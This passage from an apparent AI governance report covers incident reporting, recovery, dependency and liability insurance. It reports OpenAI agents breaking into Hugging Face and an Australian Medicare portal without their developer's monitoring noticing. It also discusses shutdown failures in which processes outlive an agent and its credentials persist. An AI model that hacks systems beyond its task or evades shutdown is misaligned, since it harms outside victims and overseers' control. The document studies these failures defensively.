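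- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had been hacked. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.
- On 19 July, an alert about the agents' activity in OpenAI's own systems started an investigation. On 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended, OpenAI linked it to its own models. It went public a day later.

Detection failed here. A reporting deadline would have made no difference, because OpenAI disclosed its role within a day of learning of it, which would meet every deadline in the table. The victim noticed the intrusion before OpenAI, whose agents were responsible. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* quotes the company's concession that early signals could have prompted an earlier response. The May observation should have led to a fresh safety decision before hacking tests resumed, but the people making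 that decision did not have that information.

OpenAI has since widened its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning. It says the present system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight from this incident, so the claim is weak evidence that the system would give early warning of the next one. Outside reviewers have also found gaps in a developer's monitoring of its own agents, and the developer then extended that monitoring.

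The second breach to come to light had happened earlier, on 19 June, when an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible, keeps for security tips from the public, and staff opened the email the next afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

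Of those 92 days, 54 passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, another 29 before it told anyone in Australia, and nine inside the Australian government. If a 72-hour deadline had run from 12 August, the email would have arrived 26 days sooner. More than half the delay came before detection, and no deadline in the table would have shortened that part. OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A deadline that runs from the developer's own determination would let it take that time before the deadline began.

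Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The breach would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident under California or Illinois law. Those laws also direct reports to state agencies or the police, so they would not have obliged OpenAI to tell the organisation it had harmed. From January, Illinois will require large developers to file three named contacts with the state. Developers also need a staffed government address that confirms receipt, because an urgent warning in Australia sat for a day and a half in a mailbox meant for the public.

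Australia plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027.

### Why companies under-report

Privacy limits what a developer can see. Hospitals and banks often want contracts that bar the developer from keeping their requests, which prevents it from checking them for misuse. Automated filters that store only flagged requests, and only briefly, help, and the customer can do the monitoring itself. But privacy is a weak reason to withhold a report of a known incident. Illinois requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short, plain statement, which rarely needs personal details.

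Even an accurate monitor can overwhelm reviewers with false alarms when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose a service handles ten million requests a day, of which ten are seriously dangerous. A monitor that catches nine of them and wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000 would produce about 10,000 false alarms. At five minutes each, checking them would take more than 100 people a full working day. Tired reviewers start dismissing flags, so dangerous requests can go unreported. A second automated check that removes 99% of the false alarms would leave about 100, which one or two people could check, but it might miss one more real case. The company should also plant known dangerous requests in the queue and measure how many its reviewers catch.

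Fear of lawsuits is the hardest reason for not reporting to address, because it can be rational. A written report of a near miss is evidence that the company knew of the danger. Suppose reporting an incident would add $20 million to a developer's expected legal costs, and an unreported incident has a one-in-five chance of being discovered. Illinois's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, so the expected fine for not reporting is $200,000. Concealment would also damage the company's reputation and its standing with a jury, but the fine itself adds almost no incentive to report.

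Lawmakers have tried to reassure companies about reporting incidents. Berman and Oberfield note that companies reporting in New York can distinguish what they controlled from what others controlled. In the EU, the Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm network act legal, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, doubts that this principle will hold in practice. The facts in a report could still help a victim build a case.

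California and Illinois also keep incident reports confidential. CalMatters (2025) found that the public cannot obtain California's reports through records requests, and that the reports go to legislators and the governor, sometimes with trade secrets removed. Confidentiality makes reporting less damaging for a developer, but other developers learn little from the incidents. Yearly anonymised summaries begin in 2027 in California and by 1 January 2029 in Illinois. An incident reported in Illinois in January 2027 might therefore not appear in a summary for two years, by which time the model could be obsolete.

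### Confidential reporting, as in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, spreads such warnings. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Analysts may phone the reporter for details. They then remove everything that identifies the person, issue an alert if the hazard is urgent, and add the report to a public database. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying, funds the system but does not use the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. It also waives the penalty for a pilot who broke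 a rule by accident, reported it within ten days and has had a clean record for the past five years. NASA has received more than two million reports.

The nearest proposal for AI comes from the Australian government's review of the Medicare breach. It recommends exploring protections for developers and others who disclose AI incidents and near misses, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The protections would be modelled on Australia's existing "limited use" rules, which restrict what agencies may do with information that companies volunteer about cyberattacks. The review also suggests considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. The two could work together if the protections covered prompt, honest reports and the offence covered companies that ignored what they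 had learned. If the government creates the offence first, lawyers will advise companies to write down as little as possible.

In 2024, US Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis proposed a federal database of AI security and safety incidents, including near misses, but Congress did not pass their bill. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, collects incidents from news reports and other public sources. It is useful for finding patterns in known failures but cannot include near misses that companies kept secret.

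The aviation reporting system would be difficult to copy directly for AI. Thousands of crews fly the same type of aircraft, so removing a pilot's name usually hides who filed a report. Few companies build frontier models, so rivals could often guess the developer from a description of the fault. A detailed account of how someone nearly obtained help with a pathogen could also be useful to another attacker. An AI reporting system would need a body separate from the regulator to receive reports, alerts that describe the fault without explaining how to exploit it, and a fuller, restricted version for developers and defenders who can fix it.

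It would also need to take reports from individual employees, as NASA does. Illinois protects staff responsible for assessing or managing critical risks when they report a serious danger to the authorities, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting. A member of the OpenAI team that saw the agents reach the internet in May could have reported it through a confidential channel without first persuading a manager that it was an emergency.

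Nobody knows what fraction of cases people report voluntarily, so anyone using the reports to estimate losses has to correct for the missing ones.

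## Preparing recovery for the system and for those who depend on it

When monitoring shows that a system is doing harm, its operator has to stop the harm quickly, which requires control of the machines, and repair the damage. Switching the system off can hurt everyone who relied on it, so protecting them requires a working substitute that somebody prepared months earlier.

### Limiting harm the system is causing

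Suppose the grid operator has let its AI agent handle maintenance and purchasing as well, and a faulty update reaches it one evening. Overnight the agent changes protection settings at 40 substations, cancels inspections, pays some suppliers twice and emails customers false warnings of power cuts. The staff who discover this at 6 a.m. should work through these steps, several of them at once:

1. **Stop the agent,** along with any other processes it started.
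2. **Isolate it.** Cut the network connections of the machines it ran on, so that anything still running cannot reach the substations.
3. **Revoke its credentials,** including any passwords, keys or accounts it created for itself.
4. **Return to an earlier version** of the model, filters, standing instructions, tools and stored memory. The developer must have kept that version ready to run, and somebody must check that it lacks the fault.
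5. **Reverse its actions.** Restore the settings, rebook the inspections and recover the duplicate payments.
6. **Notify** the developer, other customers with the same update, the people affected and, within the legal deadlines, the authorities.
7. **Repair what remains,** and check every system that used the agent's output, because the errors may have spread.

Even stopping the system can fail. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies methods from aviation and nuclear safety to a coding agent that a developer uses internally. Its failure scenarios include a shutdown that needs the agent's cooperation, processes that keep running after the agent that launched them has stopped, and a stored access token that still works after staff have changed the permissions. Stopping an agent halfway through an operation can also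 corrupt the data. Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed a typical developer from public documents and had no operational records, so their scenarios are possibilities for a company to check, not failures they observed.

A correct order to stop can also come too late if the decision procedure is slow or a warning sits in a queue. In the public documents that give a figure, a person reviews a suspicious session about 30 minutes after it ends. An agent that changed one setting a second would make 1,800 changes in 30 minutes.

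Reversing an agent's actions is usually the hardest step in recovery. *Revisable by Design* separates an agent's internal state, which engineers can always roll back, from its changes to the outside world, which they can roll back only in part. For example, reinstalling an earlier version of an agent does not restore the substation settings it changed. The standard method in computing, the saga pattern, splits a long job into steps and pairs each with another step that undoes it. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of sending a cancellation message after a mistaken notification, and lists completed financial settlements and deleted archives among the actions that nobody can reverse.

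*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends sorting actions in advance by whether staff can undo them fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit permission for those that staff cannot undo. The grid operator could let the agent adjust settings that staff can restore, but require an engineer's approval before it cuts power to a hospital. An agent's work is harder to undo once other agents have acted on it.

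Few designs offer any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Restarting an agent can repeat its actions, so the suppliers get paid a third time. The survey recommends linking each outside action to the records that justified it, so that staff who find a false record can list everything the agent did because of it.

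Some harm is beyond the reach of most of these steps.

| Step | Released weights | Leaked data | Physical harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, isolate, revoke credentials | Impossible for copies on other people's computers | Closes the leak, but does not reach the copies | Prevents further harm only |
| Return to an earlier version | Impossible for those copies | No help with data already out | No help with harm already done |
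| Reverse the actions | Impossible | Impossible for medical records or trade secrets | Impossible for deaths and many injuries |
| Notify | Warn defenders what the model can do | Warn the people in the data | Warn anyone still in danger |
| Repair | Fix the flaws that the model could exploit | Replace leaked passwords and keys | Treat, rebuild and compensate |

### Measuring dependency

To measure dependency, or what users would lose without the service, a developer or regulator needs four figures: the number of dependents, the daily cost of an interruption to each, the time each needs to get a substitute working, and the number of those substitutes that run on the same underlying model. The first three give a simple estimate:

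*interruption loss = dependents × daily cost × days to fallback.*

Suppose 3,000 hospitals use a document tool to write discharge instructions. If losing it costs each hospital $40,000 a day in staff time and delayed discharges, and each needs five days to start using another product, the total loss is $600 million.

Suppose that 1,800 of the hospitals have chosen a substitute that runs on the same model. Withdrawing the model disables both products, and those hospitals need 20 days to find and test something else. They lose $1.44 billion and the other 1,200 lose $240 million, for a total of $1.68 billion, which puts the service over the $1 billion threshold for coverage. Such overlap is likely to be common because most deployments run on models from three companies.

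Substitutes can also run short. In a policy note on AI and systemic financial risk, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues point to the small number of suppliers and the high cost of switching between them. If suppliers could move only 100 hospitals a day, the last hospital would wait 30 days and the average one about 15. The loss would be $1.8 billion even if every substitute worked.

The formula treats each day as equally costly, which is rarely true. A hospital can put off paperwork for a day but not for a week, whereas the worst damage to a power grid may come in the first few minutes. An estimate should therefore add up costs day by day for each group of users. It should include the continuing cost of a substitute that works less well, and count deaths and injuries separately. The developer often does not know its customers' customers, so it has to ask deployers for figures on them.

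Operators may also keep a dangerous system running because so many people depend on it. Switching off the hospitals' tool costs $120 million a day. If the tool had a 1% chance each day of causing a $5 billion disaster, the expected harm would be $50 million a day, and leaving it on would look cheaper. If a tested fallback cut the cost of interruption to $20 million a day, switching it off would be the better choice.

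Carlucci and colleagues list as a hazard any technical or operational dependency that prevents a safe rollback or emergency shutdown, and they want developers never to create one. If one appears anyway, the developer should restore its ability to shut the system down before the system takes any more safety-relevant actions. If harm has already followed, the developer should cut the system off by other means, such as isolating the network, and redesign the deployment before using it again. They wrote these rules for a developer's internal agents, but they would suit a grid operator equally well.

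This is still a research proposal, and the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois contain no such rule. From December 2027, the EU's rules for high-risk systems will require that the person overseeing a system can interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, but that is of little use to an operator that cannot run the service without the system.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

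Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the order, which arrived by letter three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday. It barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. The letter gave no details of the security concern.

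Americans lost access too, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that called Fable 5 about once a minute that evening. The first call failed at 9:59 p.m., 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived, with an error message that recommended Opus 4.8, a less powerful Anthropic model. *Total Recall*, by the research firm Forrester, points out that Anthropic could have kept other customers connected if it had been able to show that it could exclude foreigners. A developer that can switch off one function, region or group of customers can comply with a narrow order, or contain a narrow fault, without cutting off everyone else. However, checking nationality would mean collecting sensitive data about every user.

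On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed access to Mythos 5 to resume for selected American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) cited an unnamed source who put their number at more than 100, and quoted a free-speech group's complaint that nobody knew how the government had picked them. Restoring access for the most critical users first makes sense, and a developer could agree the order with its customers in advance.

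The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to a letter from the Commerce Secretary quoted in Mint's *'We'll begin restoring access tomorrow'*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. The restored version had a new filter that blocked the bypass behind the order in over 99% of cases, but it also stopped more coding requests that were harmless, which then went to Opus 4.8. Companies that had built products on the original version would have needed to retest those products.

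Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, measured the effect on software developers. Hua used public records from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to compare 297 people who had used Fable 5 in its first three days with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. The main measure was the share of proposed code changes that became part of a project within seven days. Access to Fable 5 raised that share by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from −1.4 to +4.3, so the true effect could be zero. The 297 developers also did not propose fewer changes during the suspension. They each averaged 4.8 a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards.

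They also switched models almost at once. During the suspension, the share of their changes that named Fable 5 fell from 82.3% to 0.9%, while 74.6% named Opus 4.8. After Fable 5 returned, only 26.9% named it. In the formula, the time to fallback was close to zero and the daily cost was too small to detect.

These figures come from a very favourable case. The model was three days old, Forrester thought that most large companies had not yet built anything important on it, and a close substitute was already available in the same software. The measure would also barely change if the model were somewhat worse, because more than 90% of the group's changes went through even before Fable 5 existed, and in a sample of 2,019 the authors themselves had accepted 95%. Hua did not study the security teams that lost Mythos 5 for two weeks or more while they were looking for flaws.

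Withdrawing a model that companies had relied on for a year would be a harder test, and losing every model from one developer would be harder still. Forrester advises companies to list every process that depends on one named model, use software that can redirect requests to another supplier, and test the fallback before they need it. They should ask their own suppliers to do the same, since a payroll or helpdesk product may contain a model the customer does not know about. Forrester also warns that the law may prevent a developer from giving notice, in which case a contract promising 90 days' notice would not help.

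### What to borrow from finance

Financial firms have the most developed rules on losing a supplier. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes the British ones. A firm must identify its important services and set an impact tolerance for each, meaning the most disruption it could tolerate. It must map everything the service depends on and show that it could stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. If a bank sets a tolerance of two days for payments, but its fraud checks depend on a model that would take ten days to replace, it must speed up the replacement or keep another way of checking payments. The transition period ended in 2025, and the rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology.

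Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms to have tested exit plans for technology services that support critical functions. Contracts for these services must also require the supplier to keep the service running during a transition period. Such a clause would work in a commercial dispute, but a supplier could not honour it under a government order like the one in June.

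A single bank cannot see how many of its competitors rely on the same supplier. Britain therefore lets the Treasury designate "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten financial stability, which financial regulators oversee directly. DORA has a similar scheme. In July 2026 Shelby still reported that commentators expected major AI and cloud companies to be designated. These financial rules do not cover hospitals, water companies or electricity grids.

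Shelby argues that the rules need adapting to AI, because a model can keep answering on time while its answers get worse. Software that checks only whether a service is running would miss this, so firms should also set a tolerance for wrong answers. A hospital might treat its document tool as having failed, and return to manual notes, once more than one discharge note in 500 contains a dangerous error. Applying such a limit is harder when the developer hosts the model and can change it without telling the hospital.

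Shelby sorts uses of AI by how critical they are and by what would replace them. A use is substitutable if another model could take over, degradable if the service could continue in a reduced or manual form, and irreducible if the service could not continue. A bank's customer-service assistant is degradable while the bank keeps a staffed call centre. A model that screens payments becomes irreducible once the bank has scrapped the rule-based system it replaced. Shelby puts critical, irreducible uses in the top tier and says that the board should know about them and the firm should work to create an alternative. The framework is a sensible way to set priorities, but Shelby has applied it only to invented examples.

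### Closing a service for good

Exit plans help customers leave a supplier, but the supplier also needs a plan for its own closure. In its guide to wind-down planning, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority asks firms to work out what could force them to close, how long an orderly closure would take, and what staff and money it would need. The frontier AI laws have no equivalent.

A developer should base its wind-down plan on the critical customers that would take longest to move to another product. If they need 90 days, the developer must begin to close while it can still pay for at least 90 days of computing and staff, using money that its other creditors cannot claim first. The plan should also name the people who would keep the service running, the order in which customers would leave, and how they would get their data back.

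The model's weights need their own plan, because they may be the most valuable thing a bankrupt developer owns and creditors will want to sell them to the highest bidder. The plan should state who may buy a hazardous model, who will guard it in the meantime, and when the remaining copies must be destroyed.

If the developer is withdrawing the model because it is dangerous, customers may not have 90 days. The developer could keep only the low-risk functions running, or move everyone to a weaker model, as happened in June. A weaker model from the same developer is a good fallback for an outage or a legal order, but it may have the same flaw if the two models share training data. For a critical use, the fallback should come from another developer or involve no AI. Some customers could keep an open-weight model on their own computers. No supplier could switch it off, but nobody could recall it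 if it proved dangerous.

### Rehearsing recovery

Rehearsals can start with a tabletop exercise. Someone announces at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday that the model will stop working within five hours, and the participants have to say who decides what, whom they will call and which service gets priority.

The next exercise uses a copy of the real system. The organisers plant 200 faulty changes among the agent's normal work and ask the staff to find and undo them. If the staff find 190, one in 20 would have stayed in place after a real incident. The exercise should also include restarting the agent to check that it does not carry out old instructions again.

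Finally, the operator switches the live system off. This carries some risk, so the grid operator should begin with one district on a quiet day, with the model ready to be switched back on. Later exercises should last several days, because a backlog and tired staff may not cause trouble until the third day. The operator should record how long people took to notice the problem, decide what to do, stop the system and get the fallback working, and how many errors they made while using it. It should compare the times with its tolerance and repeat the exercise after any major change to the system.

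If a hospital issues 1,000 discharge notes a day and a nurse can write 25, its manual fallback needs 40 nurses. If the hospital has kept only four people for the work, it can produce a tenth of the notes. Shelby calls such fallbacks "fictional" and argues that a manual method counts as a fallback only if the firm staffs it, keeps people skilled in it and practises it.

An outsider can often tell that a plan exists only on paper:

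- Nobody has switched the system off since it went live.
- The plan does not say which model the backup runs on, or it turns out to be the same one.
- The time needed to switch over is a guess, or is longer than the tolerance.
- The plan relies on weeks of notice from the supplier.
- It treats every action as reversible, and has no list of those that are not.
- Named people can expand the system's use, but nobody in particular can restrict it. Carlucci and colleagues found this imbalance in developers' published frameworks, although internal documents may fill the gap.
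- Every rehearsal has gone perfectly, which usually means that the exercises were too easy.

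## Estimating foreseeable harm

A tested recovery plan reduces a loss, but someone still has to bear the rest. Financial provision covers only the part for which someone is legally liable, so an estimate of harm has to start with the liability rules.

### Whose losses count

Most accident claims in the United States rest on negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Trout and colleagues expect AI negligence cases to depend on the Hand formula, which compares the cost of a further precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a safeguard costing $2 million a year would halve a 1% yearly chance of a $500 million accident. It would cut expected harm by $2.5 million a year, so a developer that left it out would be negligent. If the safeguard cost $4 million a year, leaving it out would be reasonable, and the victims would collect nothing.

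Victims also have to prove from outside the company that it was careless. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that many AI labs disclose too little about their safety measures and testing for anyone to establish liability after harm occurs.

Product liability depends on whether the product was defective. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), US courts are unsure whether an AI model is a product. The institute's proposed model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers.

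The EU's new Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Victims must prove that the product was defective and caused their loss, but not that anyone was careless. A court can presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is probably true. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, and damage to private property or data, so a factory could not recover lost output under the directive.

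American courts apply strict liability to activities such as blasting with dynamite, which stay dangerous even when everyone takes care. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, wants courts or state legislatures to add advanced AI to this category, so that juries would not have to work out what reasonable care means in a new field. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally reserved the category for risks of physical harm, so applying it to stolen data or lost money would extend it beyond its usual scope.

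The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), the model bill described earlier, would create strict liability under state law, but only for catastrophic harm. Victims would have to show that a frontier model caused the harm, and the developer could not argue in its defense that the model had acted on its own or contrary to its design. A developer that paid all the damages could recover shares from the other frontier developers behind the model, including one whose model a rival had distilled. Porcaro would also hold the model's user liable, whereas the bill leaves victims to sue deployers and users under other laws.

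To see how much the choice of rule matters, suppose an attacker uses a frontier model to black out a region. The harm totals $5 billion: $300 million for deaths and injuries, $200 million for damaged homes, $500 million for companies' damaged equipment, and $4 billion in lost business at firms that suffered no physical damage.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What the developer might owe |
|---|---|---|
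| Negligence | In force in the United States | Up to $1 billion if it was careless; courts usually reject claims for lost business without physical damage |
| EU directive | Applies from 9 December 2026 | Up to $500 million if the model was defective |
| Model strict liability bill | Proposed only | Up to $5 billion, if courts count the lost business |
| Illinois SB 3444 | A bill when reported in April 2026 | Possibly nothing |

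The last row is a bill that OpenAI supported. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that the bill would protect developers from lawsuits over critical harms if they had published safety and transparency reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Estimates of the money needed for the same blackout could therefore range from nothing to $5 billion.

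### Contracts that cap what a developer owes

Contracts reduce the sum further when the victim is a customer. Software suppliers commonly cap their total liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. They also tend to exclude consequential losses, such as income lost because the software failed. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI providers often use such exclusions, which leave users with the cost of an agent's mistakes.

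The 3,000 hospitals would lose $1.68 billion if the developer withdrew their document tool. If each paid $60,000 a year for it, a contract that capped liability at twelve months' fees would limit their combined claims to $180 million, about 11% of the loss. Excluding consequential losses could reduce that to almost nothing.

The cap binds only the parties to the contract. A patient who takes a wrong dose because of a faulty discharge note can sue both the hospital and the developer. But if the patient sues only the hospital, the hospital can recover at most $60,000 from the developer. A deployer that negotiates a low price for an important system may also be accepting a low cap.

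The model strict liability bill would override contract terms that limit liability or force victims into arbitration, and would void clauses that make customers cover a developer's liability under the act. Ordinary losses would stay under the cap. The bill requires no insurance or reserves, so after a $5 billion judgment, victims would depend on whatever money the developer still had.

If the developer's liability were capped, a provision of $180 million would cover everything it owed the hospitals and still leave them $1.5 billion short. An estimate of harm should therefore include both the total and the part the developer would owe.

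### Foreseeable in law, probable in insurance

To decide whether harm was foreseeable, a court asks whether a careful company could have anticipated harm of that kind. The court decides this after the harm has happened and does not need a probability. An insurer has to set a price beforehand, so it needs to estimate roughly how often such harm will happen and how much it will cost.

Some harms are foreseeable but have no known probability. A developer that publishes a threshold for its model's help with pathogens can hardly call a pathogen attack unforeseeable, yet nobody knows whether the yearly chance is one in 100 or one in 100,000. Conversely, an insurer that covers 10,000 similar chatbots may learn that about 30 cause a claim each year without being able to anticipate what any of them will do wrong.

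Under the model bill, a developer that publishes a model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any copy or derivative for five years after release. The developer's own list of risks could then become evidence of what it foresaw, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep the list short.

Foreseeable harms with unknown probabilities still belong in the estimate, because someone may have to pay for them and leaving them out amounts to assuming that they cost nothing. The estimator should give them a range and explain its basis.

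### From scenarios to a loss distribution

Insurers face the same problem when they estimate losses from hurricanes and large cyberattacks. They list what could go wrong, estimate how often each event would happen and how much it would cost, and combine these estimates into a loss distribution, which gives the chance of each possible yearly loss.

A useful scenario names the trigger, the people affected, and how the event ends, because a scenario such as "the model fails" is too vague for estimating harm. For example, suppose a faulty model update reaches 3,000 hospitals, each hospital issues 100 discharge notes a day, one note in 500 contains a wrong dose, and staff find the fault after three days. The hospitals would issue 900,000 notes, 1,800 of them with a wrong dose, and a doctor could estimate how many of those errors would injure someone.

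It is easy to forget a whole type of loss. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, in *Machine State of Mind*, offer a checklist from CyberCube, a company that models cyber risk for insurers. They sort AI losses into six families:

- legal exposure from the way a model was built, such as copyright claims
- bad information that a person then acts on
- bad decisions that the AI carries out itself
- accidents and attacks in the physical world
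- new ways to exploit people and machines
- failure or withdrawal of a model or another part of the AI supply chain.

Insurers can mark which of their policies cover each family, which exclude it and which leave coverage unclear. The framework gives no loss figures or probabilities, so it is useful only for finding scenarios.

Estimates of accident frequency can come from past incidents, tests or expert judgment. Counts of past incidents need correcting for unreported events. If a database lists 12 serious accidents in three years and probably contains half of those that occurred, the better estimate is eight a year.

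Severity is the cost of one event, including injuries, repairs, response and halted work. Published figures often cover only part of it. CSIS's *Who Pays?* lists ransoms of $4.4 million paid by Colonial Pipeline in 2021 and $19 million paid by the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges in 2026, but these figures exclude the cost of repairs and halted work.

Exposure is the number of chances for something to go wrong, such as requests handled or hours in control of equipment. Outsiders find this hard to measure. Laux and colleagues point out that an external scan can show that a company uses a given model, but cannot easily show what the company uses it for.

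The next step is to add accumulation, the risk of many losses occurring together. Besides the shared models discussed earlier, Trout and colleagues list four sources of this risk: reliance on three cloud companies that supply about 60% of the computing behind AI agents, flaws in widely used tools, agents that set off one another's mistakes, and court rulings. A single judgment can raise the expected claims against every company in an insurer's portfolio at once. Many application developers keep a second supplier's model ready, which reduces the danger from any one model.

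Xu and colleagues give a formula for the risk that remains however many customers an insurer adds. Suppose every year is either ordinary, with an average loss of *I* per customer, or has a shared failure, with an average loss of *S*. If a shared failure has a yearly chance *q*, the variance of the average loss per customer approaches

*q(1 − q)(S − I)²*

as the number of customers grows. With *q* = 2%, *I* = $5,000 and *S* = $500,000, the average loss is $14,900 per customer and the standard deviation stays near $69,000, whether the insurer has a thousand customers or a million.

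Finally, a computer simulates many years, randomly draws the events that happen in each and adds up their costs. This table shows the inputs for an imaginary developer, with invented probabilities.

| Scenario | Chance or number per year | Cost of each | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday errors that lead to claims | 20 claims | $500,000 | $10 million |
| Serious accident at one customer | 10% | $100 million | $10 million |
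| Faulty update that hits thousands of customers | 2% | $1.5 billion | $30 million |
| Misuse in a mass attack | 0.1% | $100 billion | $100 million |

The average loss is $150 million a year, and two-thirds of it comes from a mass attack that the developer would expect once in a thousand years. To find the 1-in-200 loss, which has a 0.5% chance of being exceeded in any year, the developer could simulate 100,000 years and rank them by loss. The 500th worst year would have a loss of about $1.5 billion, from a faulty update. That figure would be the same if the mass attack cost $1 trillion instead of $100 billion.

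### A pricing formula for AI agents

An insurer that covers a single AI agent needs a premium as well as a distribution. Trout and colleagues published a schematic formula in July 2026:

*premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)*

Suppose a bank uses an agent to handle refund requests, and an insurer covers the claims that its mistakes cause.

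**Severity** is the average cost of a claim. The insurer can start with what similar mistakes by human staff have cost, say $5,000. Trout and colleagues would also use red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the system, to put an upper bound on the cost. If testers trick the agent into paying $50,000, a loss of that size is possible. A better attacker might get more, so the bound is firm only if something outside the model enforces it, such as a payment system that blocks refunds above $50,000.

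**Probability** is the chance that a request leads to a claim. Performance tests help estimate it by running the agent on realistic work, without trying to trick it. If the agent mishandles 40 of 20,000 test requests, its error rate is one in 500. If one error in 100 leads to a claim, then one request in 50,000 does. Unlike past claims, these tests measure the current version of this agent.

**Exposure** is the amount of use. Insurers usually estimate it from a company's revenue or size, but Trout and colleagues prefer direct usage data. Model developers could supply this data, much as a device in a car reports mileage. At two million requests a year, the insurer should expect 40 claims costing $200,000 in total.

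The **System** factor adjusts for the agent's design and safeguards, and might be 0.8 if they are good. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, and that nuclear insurers' premiums have varied by up to about 40% depending on engineers' safety reports.

**Sector** adjusts for where the agent works. Mistakes in finance can bring regulators and lawsuits, so the insurer might use 1.5.

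An **accumulation** loading, say 1.25, covers losses that hit many customers together and brings the premium before profit to $300,000. With a 10% profit margin, the bank pays about $333,000 a year.

Tests can measure how often refund errors occur because such errors are common. They are much less useful for rare disasters, where the 3/*n* rule would require millions of test runs. The formula also has no separate terms for the insurer's running costs or the capital it must hold.

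Accumulation is the weakest term because it uses a multiplier on everyday claims to represent a loss that has little to do with them. Trout and colleagues say it is the most uncertain, although they think the risk is currently low or that insurers can manage it by excluding some losses. In the example, the factor of 1.25 adds $60,000 a year. If a flaw in the shared model could cost this bank $20 million once a century, that alone would average $200,000 a year.

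### Why the tail dominates

The tail of a loss distribution consists of its rare, very large losses. Nobody knows how large these losses could be for AI, and their size can matter more than everything insurers know about ordinary incidents.

Take an illustrative distribution, which nobody has fitted to real AI losses. Incident losses follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1 and a minimum of $10 million. Before any upper limit, the chance that an incident costs more than *x* is

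*$10 million ÷ x.*

A loss ten times as large is therefore ten times as rare. Of 1,000 incidents, about 100 cost more than $100 million, ten more than $1 billion and one more than $10 billion. Losses must have some limit, so we assume that no incident can cost more than *H* and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one.

| Largest possible loss (*H*) | Average loss | 99.5th percentile | Expected shortfall beyond it |
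|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $69 million | $1.7 billion | $3.6 billion |
| $1 trillion | $115 million | $2.0 billion | $12.4 billion |

If one such incident happens each year, the 99.5th percentile is the 1-in-200 loss. It barely moves when *H* becomes a hundred times larger, because incidents between $10 billion and $1 trillion make up only about 0.1% of the total. Expected shortfall, the average of the worst 0.5%, more than triples, because it includes those incidents at their full cost. If *v* is the 99.5th percentile, the shortfall is approximately

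*$2 billion × ln(H ÷ v).*

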